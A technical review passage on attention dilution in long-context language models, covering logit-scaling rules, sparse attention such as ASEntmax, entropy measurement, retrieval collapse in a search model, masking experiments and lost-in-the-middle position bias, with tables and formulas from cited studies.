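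This theory supports log *n*, but Giorlandino and Goldt's supports $\sqrt{\log n}$, and YaRN's formula grows like $(\log n)^2$ for very large extensions. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the disagreement by the gaps between logits. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of tokens whose logits lie within *t* of the highest one, including that token itself. The critical multiplier is then of the order of

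$$\Lambda=\max_{t>0}\frac{\log N(t)}{t}.$$

If the multiplier grows more slowly than Λ, the top tokens end up with nearly equal weights. If it grows faster, entropy falls to zero. Each of the three rules fits a different pattern of gaps:

- If all the other tokens lie a fixed distance *D* below the top one, Λ is log *n*/*D*, so the multiplier should grow like log *n*.
- If the logits are independent random numbers from a normal distribution, the highest one moves further from the average as *n* grows. This supplies part of the required lead, and the multiplier needs to grow only like $\sqrt{\log n}$.
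- If the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/log *n*, the multiplier has to grow like $(\log n)^2$.

Hayase and Karakida found no single best power of log *n* in trained models either. They ran Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its 8,192-token training length and varied the power of log *n* in its multiplier. Perplexity was lowest at powers of about 2 to 2.5, compared with the power of 1 in the model's own rule. They also repeated Nakanishi's experiment with learned multipliers on a 124-million-parameter GPT, where a power of 0.4 or 0.5 fitted best. The two experiments measure different things, so their best powers need not match, but both are evidence against log *n* as a universal rule.

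### Giving irrelevant tokens exactly zero weight

Dilution happens because the softmax never gives a visible token a weight of zero. Top-*k* attention avoids this by applying the softmax to only the *k* highest logits, so entropy can't exceed log *k*. With *k* = 32, a relevant token whose logit is 7 above the others keeps 97% of the weight at any context length. But *k* is fixed, so the head loses information whenever more than *k* tokens matter.

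Entmax is an alternative to the softmax that lets the number of attended tokens vary. In the version that Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, used, the weight on token *j* is

$$a_j=\max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}s_j-c\right)^2,$$

where $s_j$ is its logit and the threshold *c* takes whatever value makes the weights sum to 1. A token whose logit is at or below 2*c* gets exactly zero. If one token leads all the others by at least 2, it gets the entire weight, whether there are a hundred others or a million. Adding another token with a low logit changes nothing, whereas in a softmax it would take weight from every other token.

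Vasylenko and colleagues define complete dispersion as a normalised entropy that approaches 1 as the input length *n* grows. They prove that softmax with bounded logits always disperses completely. Entmax avoids this if the number of tokens above its threshold grows more slowly than *n* raised to some fixed power below 1. The logits may not meet this condition, since a long document may contain many distracting tokens that clear the threshold.

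Entmax with a fixed temperature may have the opposite problem and discard too many tokens, because the range of the logits tends to widen as the context grows. Adaptive-Scalable Entmax (ASEntmax) therefore multiplies the logits by $\delta+\beta(\log n)^{\gamma}$ before applying entmax. The model computes β and γ for each head and each query, and γ can be negative, which makes the multiplier fall with length.

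Vasylenko and colleagues trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens and tested them on much longer ones. In the recall task, the model had to find the values that belonged to given keys. They also trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens and asked them to find a hidden passkey in longer texts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | Recall, 256 times training length | Recall, 1,024 times | Reversing a sequence, 4 times | Passkey, 8 times |
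|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Top-*k*, *k* = 32 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.0 | – |
| Scalable-Softmax | 90.6 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 75.2 |
| Entmax | 66.8 | 9.3 | 28.5 | 1.2 |
| ASEntmax | 99.0 | 95.3 | 96.4 | 97.4 |

ASEntmax was far ahead on recall at 65,536 tokens, but giving some tokens a weight of exactly zero doesn't fully explain its success. Plain entmax also does this, yet it did worse than softmax on recall at 256 times the training length and was almost useless on the passkey test. Scalable-Softmax, which gives no token a weight of zero, reached 75.2% on the passkey test. Adapting to length seems to matter at least as much as sparsity on the recall and passkey tests, but sparsity mattered more for reversing a sequence.

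ASEntmax was worse than Scalable-Softmax at copying sequences 64 times the training length, scoring 86.6% against 95.8%. None of the tested methods could sort sequences eight times the training length, and ASEntmax scored only 25.4% on a harder passkey test at four times the training length.

Results from larger models are less favourable to sparse attention. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) uses entmax to choose blocks of text and then applies softmax within them. They argue that some existing top-*k* methods reintroduce dispersion by averaging the softmax weights of several heads before choosing blocks. On long-context tests at 16,000 tokens, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 83.6, against 78.9 and 55.0 for two top-*k* methods that skipped a similar share of the text. But full softmax attention scored 85.3, and a model trained with DashAttention and then run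 with full softmax attention scored 86.7. The block methods lose some accuracy by summarising each block, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dispersion. Still, giving every token some weight did not put an 8-billion-parameter model at a disadvantage at this length.

### Comparing entropy across lengths

A rise in entropy with context length isn't enough to show that a head has lost relevant information. Here are four heads whose behaviour follows a fixed rule as the context grows from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens:

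| Head | Raw entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy | Total weight on relevant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages all tokens, as it should | 6.91 → 11.51 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1 → 1 |
| Divides its weight over ten relevant tokens | 2.30 → 2.30 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 1 → 1 |
| Favours one relevant token in every 1,000, lead of 7 | 3.98 → 8.59 | 0.58 → 0.75 | 0.52 → 0.52 |
| Favours a single relevant token, lead of 7 | 3.98 → 11.45 | 0.58 → 0.99 | 0.52 → 0.011 |

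Raw entropy rises in three of the four heads, but only the last head has lost weight on relevant tokens. Dividing by log *n* removes the misleading rise for the head that averages everything, but it makes the second head appear to sharpen. The third head still appears to disperse, even though its share of weight on relevant tokens hasn't changed.

Zhang and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on 128 documents and averaged the attention entropy in each layer at different positions. Entropy rose steadily only in the first two layers, where attention was close to even. In all later layers it was nearly the same at 2,048 tokens as at 1,024. Normalised entropy in those layers must therefore have fallen by about 9%, because log *n* rose from 6.93 to 7.62.

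The interpretation of a rise in entropy therefore depends on the layer's depth. Veličković and colleagues illustrate dispersion in Gemma 2B by showing that entropy increases as a list of numbers gets longer, but they plot only heads in the first block. If Gemma resembles LLaMA-2, entropy would rise in that block even when the model was working well.

A fairer comparison uses a length-matched baseline, which is the entropy of the same head on similar inputs that the model handles correctly, with the same number of visible tokens. If entropy is unusually high compared with this baseline, length alone can't be the reason, though the cause may still be harmless. This baseline is hard to get beyond the training length, where the model may not handle any inputs reliably. Extrapolating from shorter texts is risky if the model scales its logits, because a larger multiplier lowers entropy even when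 the queries and keys stay the same. A model extended with YaRN therefore needs a new baseline, measured with the multiplier in place.

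## Whether dilution explains errors at long context

A head can lose weight on the relevant tokens without causing a mistake, since other heads may carry the same information and later layers can often work with a weak signal. To show that dilution causes errors, an experiment has to measure the weight on the relevant tokens, show that answers fail as it falls, and show that restoring it makes the answers correct again. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports most of this for a small search model. The evidence from arithmetic and exam questions is much weaker, and much of the drop in performance remains even when the model can't attend to irrelevant tokens.

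### A search model that loses the right document

The model, BlockSearch, has 0.6 billion parameters. Its prompt contains a whole collection of documents, each labelled with a random four-digit code, followed by a query. The model has to write the code of the document that answers the query. Each document's tokens attend only to that document, while the query attends to all of them. Position numbers restart at every document, and the query always begins at position 300. A larger collection therefore never puts the query at an unfamiliar distance from a document, which rules out one common explanation for failures on long inputs.

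Gollapudi and colleagues trained BlockSearch with 256 documents in the prompt and tested it with up to 10,000, or nearly a million tokens. They compared it with a dense retriever built from the same base model, which turns the query and each document into single vectors and ranks the documents by similarity. These are the results on MS MARCO, a set of web searches:

| Documents | BlockSearch, correct answers | Dense retriever, correct answers | Correct document's share of layer 19's output | Size of layer 19's output |
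|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 95.5% | 0.91 | 47.5 |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 75.2% | 0.74 | 45.4 |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 52.8% | 0.19 | 43.0 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 38.5% | 0.06 | 36.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20.2% | 0.01 | 30.3 |

The model begins to settle on the first digit of the code at layer 19. There, the correct document's share of the attention output fell almost to zero, but the whole output shrank by only 36%.

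The output stays large because attention weights always sum to 1. Weight that leaves the correct document goes to other documents, whose value vectors can be just as long. Suppose the correct document's value vector points east, a wrong document's points north, and both have length 10. With 90% of the weight on the correct document, the output has length 9.1. With 1% on it, the output has length 9.9 but contains almost nothing from the correct document, so monitoring only the output's size would miss the problem.

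The loss does show in the weight on the correct document, whose median fell from 0.82 to 0.002 in the six heads of layer 19 that carry the search signal. Averaging over the whole layer would have hidden much of this drop, because six other heads spread their attention regardless of the query at every collection size.

The lost weight went mainly to the content of wrong documents, whose share of the output rose from 0.28 to 0.87. Outputs for different queries also became more alike, as their median cosine similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.90. But the model still produced 78 different codes for 100 queries, so it had not fallen back on one default answer.

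### What individual heads still find

Each layer of BlockSearch has 16 heads, and each head in effect ranks the documents by the highest logit it gives to any of their tokens. With 2,500 documents, at least one head in layer 19 ranked the correct document first for 51% of queries, while the model answered 44% correctly. With 5,000 documents, the figures were 33% and 19%, and with 10,000 they were 8% and 0.2%. For some queries, therefore, a head ranked the correct document first but the model still answered incorrectly.

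"At least one head" is a lenient test, though, because the model has no way to select the correct head from the 16. When Gollapudi and colleagues added up the scores of all the heads, the correct document came first for only 6% of queries at 5,000 documents and for almost none at 10,000. At the largest size, the individual heads mostly failed to rank the correct document first too. The dilution formula doesn't predict this, because it assumes the relevant token keeps the highest logit at every length.

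Simple dilution accounts for 38%, on a logarithmic scale, of the fall in the ratio of the weight on the correct document to the weight on everything else. Between 500 and 10,000 documents, this ratio fell by a factor of about 2,800, or 7.94 nats. Making the collection 20 times larger would by itself cut the ratio by a factor of 20, or 3.00 nats, which would lower the median weight on the correct document from 0.82 to about 0.19. The remaining 4.94 nats came from a fall in the correct document's logits relative to those of other documents.

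That fall may itself result from dilution in earlier layers. Each document attends only to itself, so its keys don't depend on the rest of the collection, apart from a small effect of the changing codes. The query's vector must have changed instead, and by layer 19 that vector includes whatever earlier layers gathered from the collection. If they gathered mostly irrelevant content, the query would match the correct document less well. Dilution would then account for more than 38% of the loss, but the experiments don't test this explanation.

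### Remedies as tests of the diagnosis

Gollapudi and colleagues tried three remedies, which affect the softmax in different ways:

- A learned sink adds a constant to the softmax denominator, so a head can leave part of its weight unassigned. This shrinks every token's weight by the same factor and leaves the ratio between correct and incorrect documents unchanged.
- Scaling the logits by the logarithm of the number of documents widens the correct document's lead as the collection grows.
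- Routing uses the attention scores at layer 16 to choose 256 documents, and the layers that follow attend only to those.

If dilution is the problem, the sink should do little and the other two should help. The table shows the rounded percentage of correct answers on the largest collections. Natural Questions contains real search-engine questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that draw on two documents.

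| Model | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| With a learned sink | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| With logarithmic scaling | 17 | 30 | 57 |
| With routing | 19 | 35 | 79 |
| Dense retriever | 20 | 40 | 80 |

The results match the prediction. Accuracy also followed the weight on the correct document across versions of the model. With logarithmic scaling, the median weight at 10,000 documents was 0.019 and about 17% of answers were correct. The ordinary model had nearly the same weight, 0.018, at 5,000 documents and answered 19% correctly. This is good evidence that the weight matters more than the size of the collection, although hard queries would also lower both weight and accuracy.

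Routing is especially informative because it removes the documents that attract the least attention and keeps the strongest competitors. The correct document was among the 256 kept for 96% of MS MARCO queries. Removing the other 9,744 brought accuracy almost up to the dense retriever's level, which suggests that many weak competitors together caused much of the loss in accuracy. But 256 is also the number of documents BlockSearch was trained with, so routing both reduces dilution and returns the later layers to the document count they saw in training.

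### How much of the search loss is dilution?

The larger collections were harder to search, for reasons unrelated to the softmax. Gollapudi and colleagues built the full MS MARCO collection from 400 queries, each with its correct document and 24 similar but wrong ones. The 500-document version kept all 400 correct documents and added 100 of the wrong ones at random. It therefore contained an average of only 0.25 similar but wrong documents per query, compared with 24 in the full version.

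The dense retriever gives a rough measure of this added difficulty. It scores each document separately, so the documents don't share a fixed amount of attention. On MS MARCO it still lost 75 percentage points between the smallest and largest collections, compared with 96 for BlockSearch. If we attribute only the difference between the two models' losses to dilution, it accounts for about a fifth of BlockSearch's loss on MS MARCO, two fifths on Natural Questions and four fifths on HotpotQA, where the dense retriever lost only 20 points.

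These fractions are uncertain because dense retrievers have weaknesses too, such as compressing a whole document into one vector. On LIMIT, a test of finding who likes a given thing, BlockSearch with routing and logarithmic scaling searched 10,000 documents and found a correct one for 13.5% of queries, compared with 2.9% for the dense retriever. A model without dilution might therefore do better than the dense baseline, which would make the true effect of dilution larger.

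A second small model, trained in the same way from SmolLM2-360M, collapsed even earlier, and the correct document's share of its attention output fell from 0.64 to 0.00. Gollapudi and colleagues also tested Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model, without special training. Its accuracy on MS MARCO fell from 95.0% to 16.2%, which they take as a sign that the collapse is general. But Gemini stayed within about four points of the dense retriever at every collection size, so most of its loss could come from the harder task. Outsiders can't check this because they can't inspect its attention.

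### Encoding a context in separate pieces

BlockSearch was trained to read documents that had been processed separately. *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies how a model trained on continuous text performs when it has to do the same. The method, called parallel context encoding, splits a context into pieces whose tokens attend only within their own piece. Later tokens, such as those of a question, attend to all the pieces. Parallel encoding saves computation, but performance drops if the model wasn't trained on the format.

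Attention entropy was unusually high in these cases, and performance tended to be worse when entropy was higher. Zhang and colleagues then tried two ways of lowering entropy. One gives the pieces a shared attention sink, which is a token, usually the first in a text, that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. The other lets later tokens attend only to selected pieces. Both methods lowered entropy and narrowed the performance gap with ordinary encoding.

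Splitting a text into more pieces also makes the format less familiar, so the correlation isn't strong evidence that high entropy causes the errors. Both remedies also change more than entropy. A shared sink makes the input look more like an ordinary text with one beginning, and selection leaves fewer pieces to combine. Sharpening attention with a lower temperature, without changing the pieces, would better separate the effect of entropy from that of an unfamiliar format.

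Entropy can also rise here without dilution of the content. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention weight on the first token of a text and divides the rest evenly over ten relevant tokens. Its entropy is 0.96 nats. If the text is split into 64 pieces, each with its own first token, and the 80% spreads evenly over those 64 tokens, entropy rises to 4.29 nats, although the ten relevant tokens still have 20% of the weight.

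BlockSearch shows that a model can learn to use separately encoded documents. With 500 of them, it was as accurate as the dense retriever. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore probably explains at least part of the accuracy loss in models without this training. But the training may help partly by bringing entropy back down.

### What remains when irrelevant tokens get no attention

A more direct way to test for dilution is to stop irrelevant tokens from receiving any attention weight. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. The four tasks were adding up three of 50 listed variables, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programming exercises (HumanEval). In each problem, they put up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between the evidence and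 the question.

In one condition the irrelevant tokens were essays. In another they were whitespace. In a third, Du and colleagues masked the irrelevant tokens, so that the model attended only to the evidence and the question, just as in the short version. They also tried whitespace in front of the evidence, which kept the evidence next to the question. The table gives the drop in accuracy at 30,000 tokens, in percentage points:

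| Model and task | Essays | Whitespace in between | Whitespace in front | Masked tokens in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variables | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral, variables | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
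| Mistral, MMLU | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 41 points with essays and 26 with masked tokens across the eight rows, so nearly two thirds of the loss remained when dilution by the irrelevant tokens was impossible. That fraction varied widely, and was less than a quarter for Mistral on programming. On two tasks, Llama did worse with masked tokens than with essays.

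Du and colleagues conclude that length alone does harm, but the only difference between the masked and short prompts is the distance between the evidence and the question. Llama and Mistral encode positions so that a logit depends on how far apart two tokens are, not on their absolute positions. If the masked tokens came before the evidence instead, the calculation would be practically the same as for the short prompt. The masked results are therefore evidence that distance does harm, but they don't show that a long input does harm when the evidence stays close to the question.

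Placing whitespace in front of the evidence tests that more directly, and accuracy still fell by 14 points on average. But the model could attend to the whitespace, so dilution is possible again. Neither condition removes both dilution and distance.

Du and colleagues also asked the models to recite the evidence word for word. Llama did this correctly for 97% of the exam questions at 30,000 tokens, the same as for short prompts, even though its accuracy at answering had dropped by 24 points. This shows that Llama could access the evidence, but not that its heads gave the evidence enough weight while solving the problem. Recitation was a separate task with its own instructions, and each copied word helps the model find the next. Mistral's recitation score on the exam questions, however, fell by 29 points at the same length.

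Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K with 26,250 irrelevant tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7% when the model first recited the evidence and then solved the problem in a second prompt, using only that recitation. The second prompt removes both the irrelevant tokens and the distance they add, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two caused the errors.

### Neutral text against masked text

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated the masking experiment on exam questions with two other models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both lost between 11 and 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens, so the effect is not limited to the models that Du and colleagues used. Liu masked the irrelevant tokens by deleting them and advancing the position numbers by the same amount. The model's input is then a short text with a large jump in its position numbers, which would never have occurred in training.

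Liu then added a control that the original study lacked. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. The rest was neutral text, such as random words, which Liu either left visible or masked. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96% to 99% of the questions correctly. When Liu masked the same text so that the model couldn't attend to it, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. Input length alone therefore can't explain the loss under masking.

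Whitespace is not a neutral filler either. On exam questions, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with whitespace. Masking and whitespace, which Du and colleagues designed to be the least distracting conditions, were the most harmful here. Du and colleagues' own results still need an explanation, because essays are ordinary text and did more damage than masking in six of the eight cases. Liu didn't test visible neutral text on exam questions beyond about 4,000 tokens, so dilution, distance and distraction by the essays' content all remain possible explanations.

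Dilution seems to do no harm at these lengths when the model looks up a single fact in neutral text. A token needs a lead of about 10.4 in attention score over the others to keep half the weight among 32,000 tokens, and the model either produced a lead close to this or found the fact with a smaller one.

### Competing text

When Liu replaced the neutral text with other statements about secret codes, accuracy at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens fell to between 11% and 21%. Liu also measured the attention weight that eight selected heads gave to the original statement. Over 126,473 trials with five models, the logarithm of this weight explained 35% to 58% of the variance in how much probability the correct answer lost, while the logarithm of the context length explained only 2% to 8%.

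These percentages probably overstate what dilution explains. Some of the competing statements gave a different code for the same word, and nothing in the prompt indicated which code was right. Prompts of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 such contradictions on average. A model that fails under these conditions may have divided its attention reasonably. In prompts without contradictions, the losses were small, and attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. Liu did not alter the attention, so the results show that attention predicts errors but not that it causes them.

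Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, avoided contradictory answers. They gave models a question, one passage that contained the answer, and enough other passages to fill a 128,000-token prompt. Keeping the length fixed, they replaced more and more of the easy filler with hard distractors, which were about the same topic but did not contain the answer. Accuracy fell steeply at first and then levelled off. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, the first 10% of hard distractors caused 58% of the total drop in accuracy.

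The dilution formula predicts this shape. Gao and colleagues found that, in heads that specialise in retrieval, the correct passage had a much smaller lead over hard distractors than over easy filler. Suppose there are 1,000 other passages of equal length, and the correct passage leads easy filler by 8 and hard distractors by 2.5. If none of the other passages are hard distractors, the correct passage gets 75% of the weight. If 100 are, it gets 10.5%, and if all 1,000 are, it gets 1.2%. The first 100 hard distractors therefore cause 87% of the loss in weight.

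Another of their findings fits the formula less well. Removing distractors from a prompt helped mainly by making it shorter, unless nearly all the hard distractors were removed. In the example above, removing 50 of the 100 hard distractors raises the correct passage's weight to 18%, whether or not easy filler replaces them. If shortening the prompt helps further, then length must also do harm in some way that the weight in these heads doesn't capture.

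*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which competing text can draw a head's attention away from the evidence. One distractor may get a higher logit than the evidence, or many weaker ones may together outweigh it. High attention entropy would reveal only the second case. If the evidence has 10% of the weight, entropy is 0.33 nats when a single distractor has the other 90%, and 6.54 nats when 1,000 tokens share that 90% equally.

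### Losses that dilution doesn't explain

Several 2026 studies found performance losses that don't grow with the number of irrelevant tokens as dilution would predict. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), irrelevant text in front of a question lowered the model's score for the correct answer, but the damage levelled off at about 50 tokens. Under dilution, 300 tokens of similar text should have lowered the score considerably more than 50 did. Moving the irrelevant text elsewhere in the prompt made little difference, so its content seems to matter more than its length or position.

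In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), fact-checking accuracy generally declined as the context grew from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, even though the prompts contained the right evidence. But two Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000, whereas dilution alone would produce a steady decline.

Long inputs can also change how a model reasons about a problem. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and two newer models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, on mathematics problems. Adding irrelevant text shortened the models' chains of reasoning, but they showed no sign of misreading the problems. Their reasoning typically identified the extra text as irrelevant and then continued with the problem. If the shorter reasoning leads to more mistakes, sharper attention to the problem would not necessarily prevent them.

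Accuracy can fall at modest lengths too. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), accuracy on the simplest logical questions dropped from 99% when prompts had a median length of 133 tokens to 85.5% when the median was 2,604. Longer proofs separately reduced accuracy by a comparable amount. The study didn't measure attention, and the longer prompts probably contained facts that competed with the relevant ones, so dilution could account for some, all or none of the drop at longer prompt lengths.

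The case for dilution is therefore strongest for search among thousands of similar documents, where it explains between a fifth and most of the loss, depending on the collection. It explains little when a model looks up one fact in neutral text of up to 32,000 tokens, because there is hardly any loss to explain. Its contribution to errors on reasoning tasks is unknown. A good test would keep the evidence next to the question, add visible neutral text in front, and measure the attention weight on the evidence while the model solves the problem as well as while it recites the evidence.

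## How a token's position affects the attention it gets

Moving a fact within a prompt changes neither the prompt's length nor the other text competing for attention. Attention dilution alone would therefore leave accuracy the same, so any change in accuracy must come from some other effect of position. The best-known evidence of such an effect dates from 2023, and newer models show it much less consistently.

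### The lost-in-the-middle experiment

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave language models 2,655 real search-engine questions, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others were the closest matches that did not. They then moved the answer passage through the list. With 20 passages, the percentages of correct answers were:

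| Place of the answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | MPT-30B-Instruct | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 68.6 |
| 5th | 57.2 | 55.9 | 51.8 | 57.4 |
| 10th | 53.8 | 56.8 | 52.2 | 55.3 |
| 15th | 55.4 | 57.2 | 52.7 | 52.5 |
| 20th | 63.2 | 60.1 | 56.3 | 55.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages, which was better than it did when the answer was in the tenth passage. Its accuracy was high when the answer was near the start or end and low when it was in the middle. Claude-1.3 and MPT showed a much weaker version of this pattern, with accuracy varying by less than five percentage points. For LongChat, the advantage was mainly at the start.

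In a second task, models had to return the value stored under a random key among up to 300 key-value pairs. In the worst position, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer context found only 45.6% of the values. It found all of them when Liu and colleagues put the key before the data as well as after. A model that masks later positions can't use a question that comes after the data while it reads the data, but it can if the question also comes first. The same change hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages.

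### Position effects in later models

By 2024 the pattern had shifted. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that they generally did best when the fact they needed was near the end. On long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start.

*Context Rot* (2025), by the retrieval software company Chroma, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma hid a sentence in essays or research papers at 11 positions and eight input lengths. Accuracy fell as inputs grew, but the sentence's position made no notable difference. Position did matter when the models had to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single odd word in it. They placed the odd word most accurately when it came early. However, that task is a poor test of attention to the input, because a model has to write thousands of identical words before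 it reaches a late position and can miscount on the way.

*Not All Needles Are Found* (January 2026) found that the effect of a fact's position on accuracy differed for almost every model. Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2 extracted facts almost perfectly at every depth, while GPT-5-mini dropped to about 80% at exactly the halfway point. Claude-4.5-haiku had the clearest U-shaped curve, and its accuracy on questions that needed an inference fell to nearly 50% in the middle. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested questions about long computer programs, most models favoured the end instead, particularly for COBOL programs.

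So there is no general curve to correct for. Models from 2025 may still be weak in the middle of the context, but only measuring the specific model and task can show this.

### How the causal mask favours early tokens

The causal mask, which hides later positions, gives early tokens more routes to the output. Token 1 can affect the last token directly, and also through every token in between. Suppose there are four tokens and every query spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see. The table shows how much of the last token's final vector comes from each input token:

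| Input token | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 52% | 26% |
| 2 | 25% | 27% | 19% |
| 3 | 25% | 15% | 16% |
| 4 | 25% | 6% | 39% |

After two layers, token 1 has more than eight times the influence of token 4, even though every attention row has the maximum possible entropy. Entropy describes one row in one layer, so it can't reveal a bias that builds up across layers.

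Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this bias eventually takes over. Let $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ be the influence of input token *j* on token *i* after *t* layers, found by multiplying the attention matrices together. For every token after the first,

$$P^{(t)}_{ij}\le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\bigr)^t,$$

where *C* and ε are positive constants. The right-hand side shrinks to zero as layers are added, so all influence ends up with token 1. The reason is that bounded logits give every visible token at least some minimum weight. Each layer therefore passes some influence back to earlier tokens, and whatever reaches token 1 stays there, because token 1 can attend only to itself.

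The theorem assumes that the query and key matrices have bounded spectral norms in every layer and that the product of the value matrices stays bounded. It covers attention-only networks with one head per layer and no position encoding. Its result concerns very deep networks. With ε = 0.001, 24 layers multiply the limit by 0.08 for token 101 but by 0.98 for token 2.

### Skip connections and the U shape

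Wu and colleagues' theorem predicts a preference for the start only, whereas real models are usually sensitive to the end as well. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, account for the difference with skip connections. They replace each attention matrix *A* with

$$R=(1-\lambda)I+\lambda A,$$

where λ is the share of the layer's output that comes from attention and *I* is the identity matrix. The last column of the table above uses λ = 0.5. The last token now keeps much of its own content, and the result is a small U.

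The causal mask moves influence towards the start with each added layer, while stronger skip connections and position encodings that favour recent tokens move it towards the end. The proofs assume that, for any cut-off point in the text, an earlier query gives the tokens before the cut-off at least as much weight as a later query does. Individual heads can break this rule, but the averaged attention in the tested models almost never did. With unlimited depth, influence still collapses onto token 1 unless the values of λ shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

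Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the predictions with ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters on three text collections. They measured each token's influence by how strongly the probability of the predicted next word responded to a small change in that token's vector. The error was the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that influence would have to move for the prediction to match. It was 0.62 for predictions without skip connections and 0.09 for predictions that used values of λ estimated from each model.

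Some of this U-shaped position bias exists before training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found that a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights was more sensitive to tokens at the start and end of its input than to tokens in the middle. Removing the position encoding hardly changed this pattern. After training, the broad U shape remained, with added spikes at the boundaries between documents.

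Neither study shows a link between the U-shaped sensitivity and wrong answers, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave that to future work. DeepSeek-v3.2 also processes text from left to right, yet it retrieved facts at every depth in the context. The architecture seems to create a positional bias that training can overcome, at least for simple retrieval.

### Position encodings that favour nearby tokens

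Many models also build distance into the attention logits. ALiBi, used in MPT and BLOOM, subtracts *m* times the distance between query and key, where *m* is a fixed slope. With a slope of 0.1, a token 100 positions back has its logit lowered by 10, which divides its weight relative to the current token by about 22,000.

Across many layers, this penalty competes with the causal mask. In Wu and colleagues' model, which again leaves out skip connections, the most influential token after *t* layers lies about

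$$x^*=\frac{t}{e^m-1}$$

positions back. For a slope of 0.1 this is 228 tokens with 24 layers and 456 with 48. A steeper slope brings the peak closer to the end of the text, and more layers move it towards the start.

RoPE, which most current open models use, rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so each attention logit depends on the distance between them. It only weakly favours nearby tokens. Wu and colleagues analysed a simplified case with only the slowest rotation, about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, and with queries and keys that start almost aligned. In that case, attention weights fall off with the square of the distance, but at 1,000 tokens the rotation has turned the two vectors only 0.1 radians apart. Chowdhury found that RoPE makes no difference in a model with random weights, but queries and keys in such a model have no alignment for the rotation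 to disturb, so this doesn't show that RoPE is irrelevant in a trained model.

### The part played by training data

Wu and colleagues also trained small attention networks to find the matching item in a list of eight. When the match was always first or last in the training data, networks with position encodings did worst on matches in the middle. When matches were equally likely at every position, this U-shaped pattern did not appear, although deeper networks were still biased towards the start.

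*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained Mistral-7B on synthetic questions whose answers could lie anywhere in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. This greatly reduced the model's difficulty using information in the middle of its context. Training on more long texts could have helped in other ways too, but the architecture did not change, so it can't have made the original weakness unavoidable.

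Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests that often come at the start of a prompt, is a less likely cause of the U-shaped curve. Liu and colleagues found the curve in MPT-30B both before and after this tuning.

### Correcting attention for position

If position bias causes the errors, removing it from the attention weights should make answers more accurate. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Tulu. They assumed that the attention a document receives is the sum of its relevance and a bias for its position. To estimate the bias, they put the same dummy document in each position and recorded its average attention weight per token.

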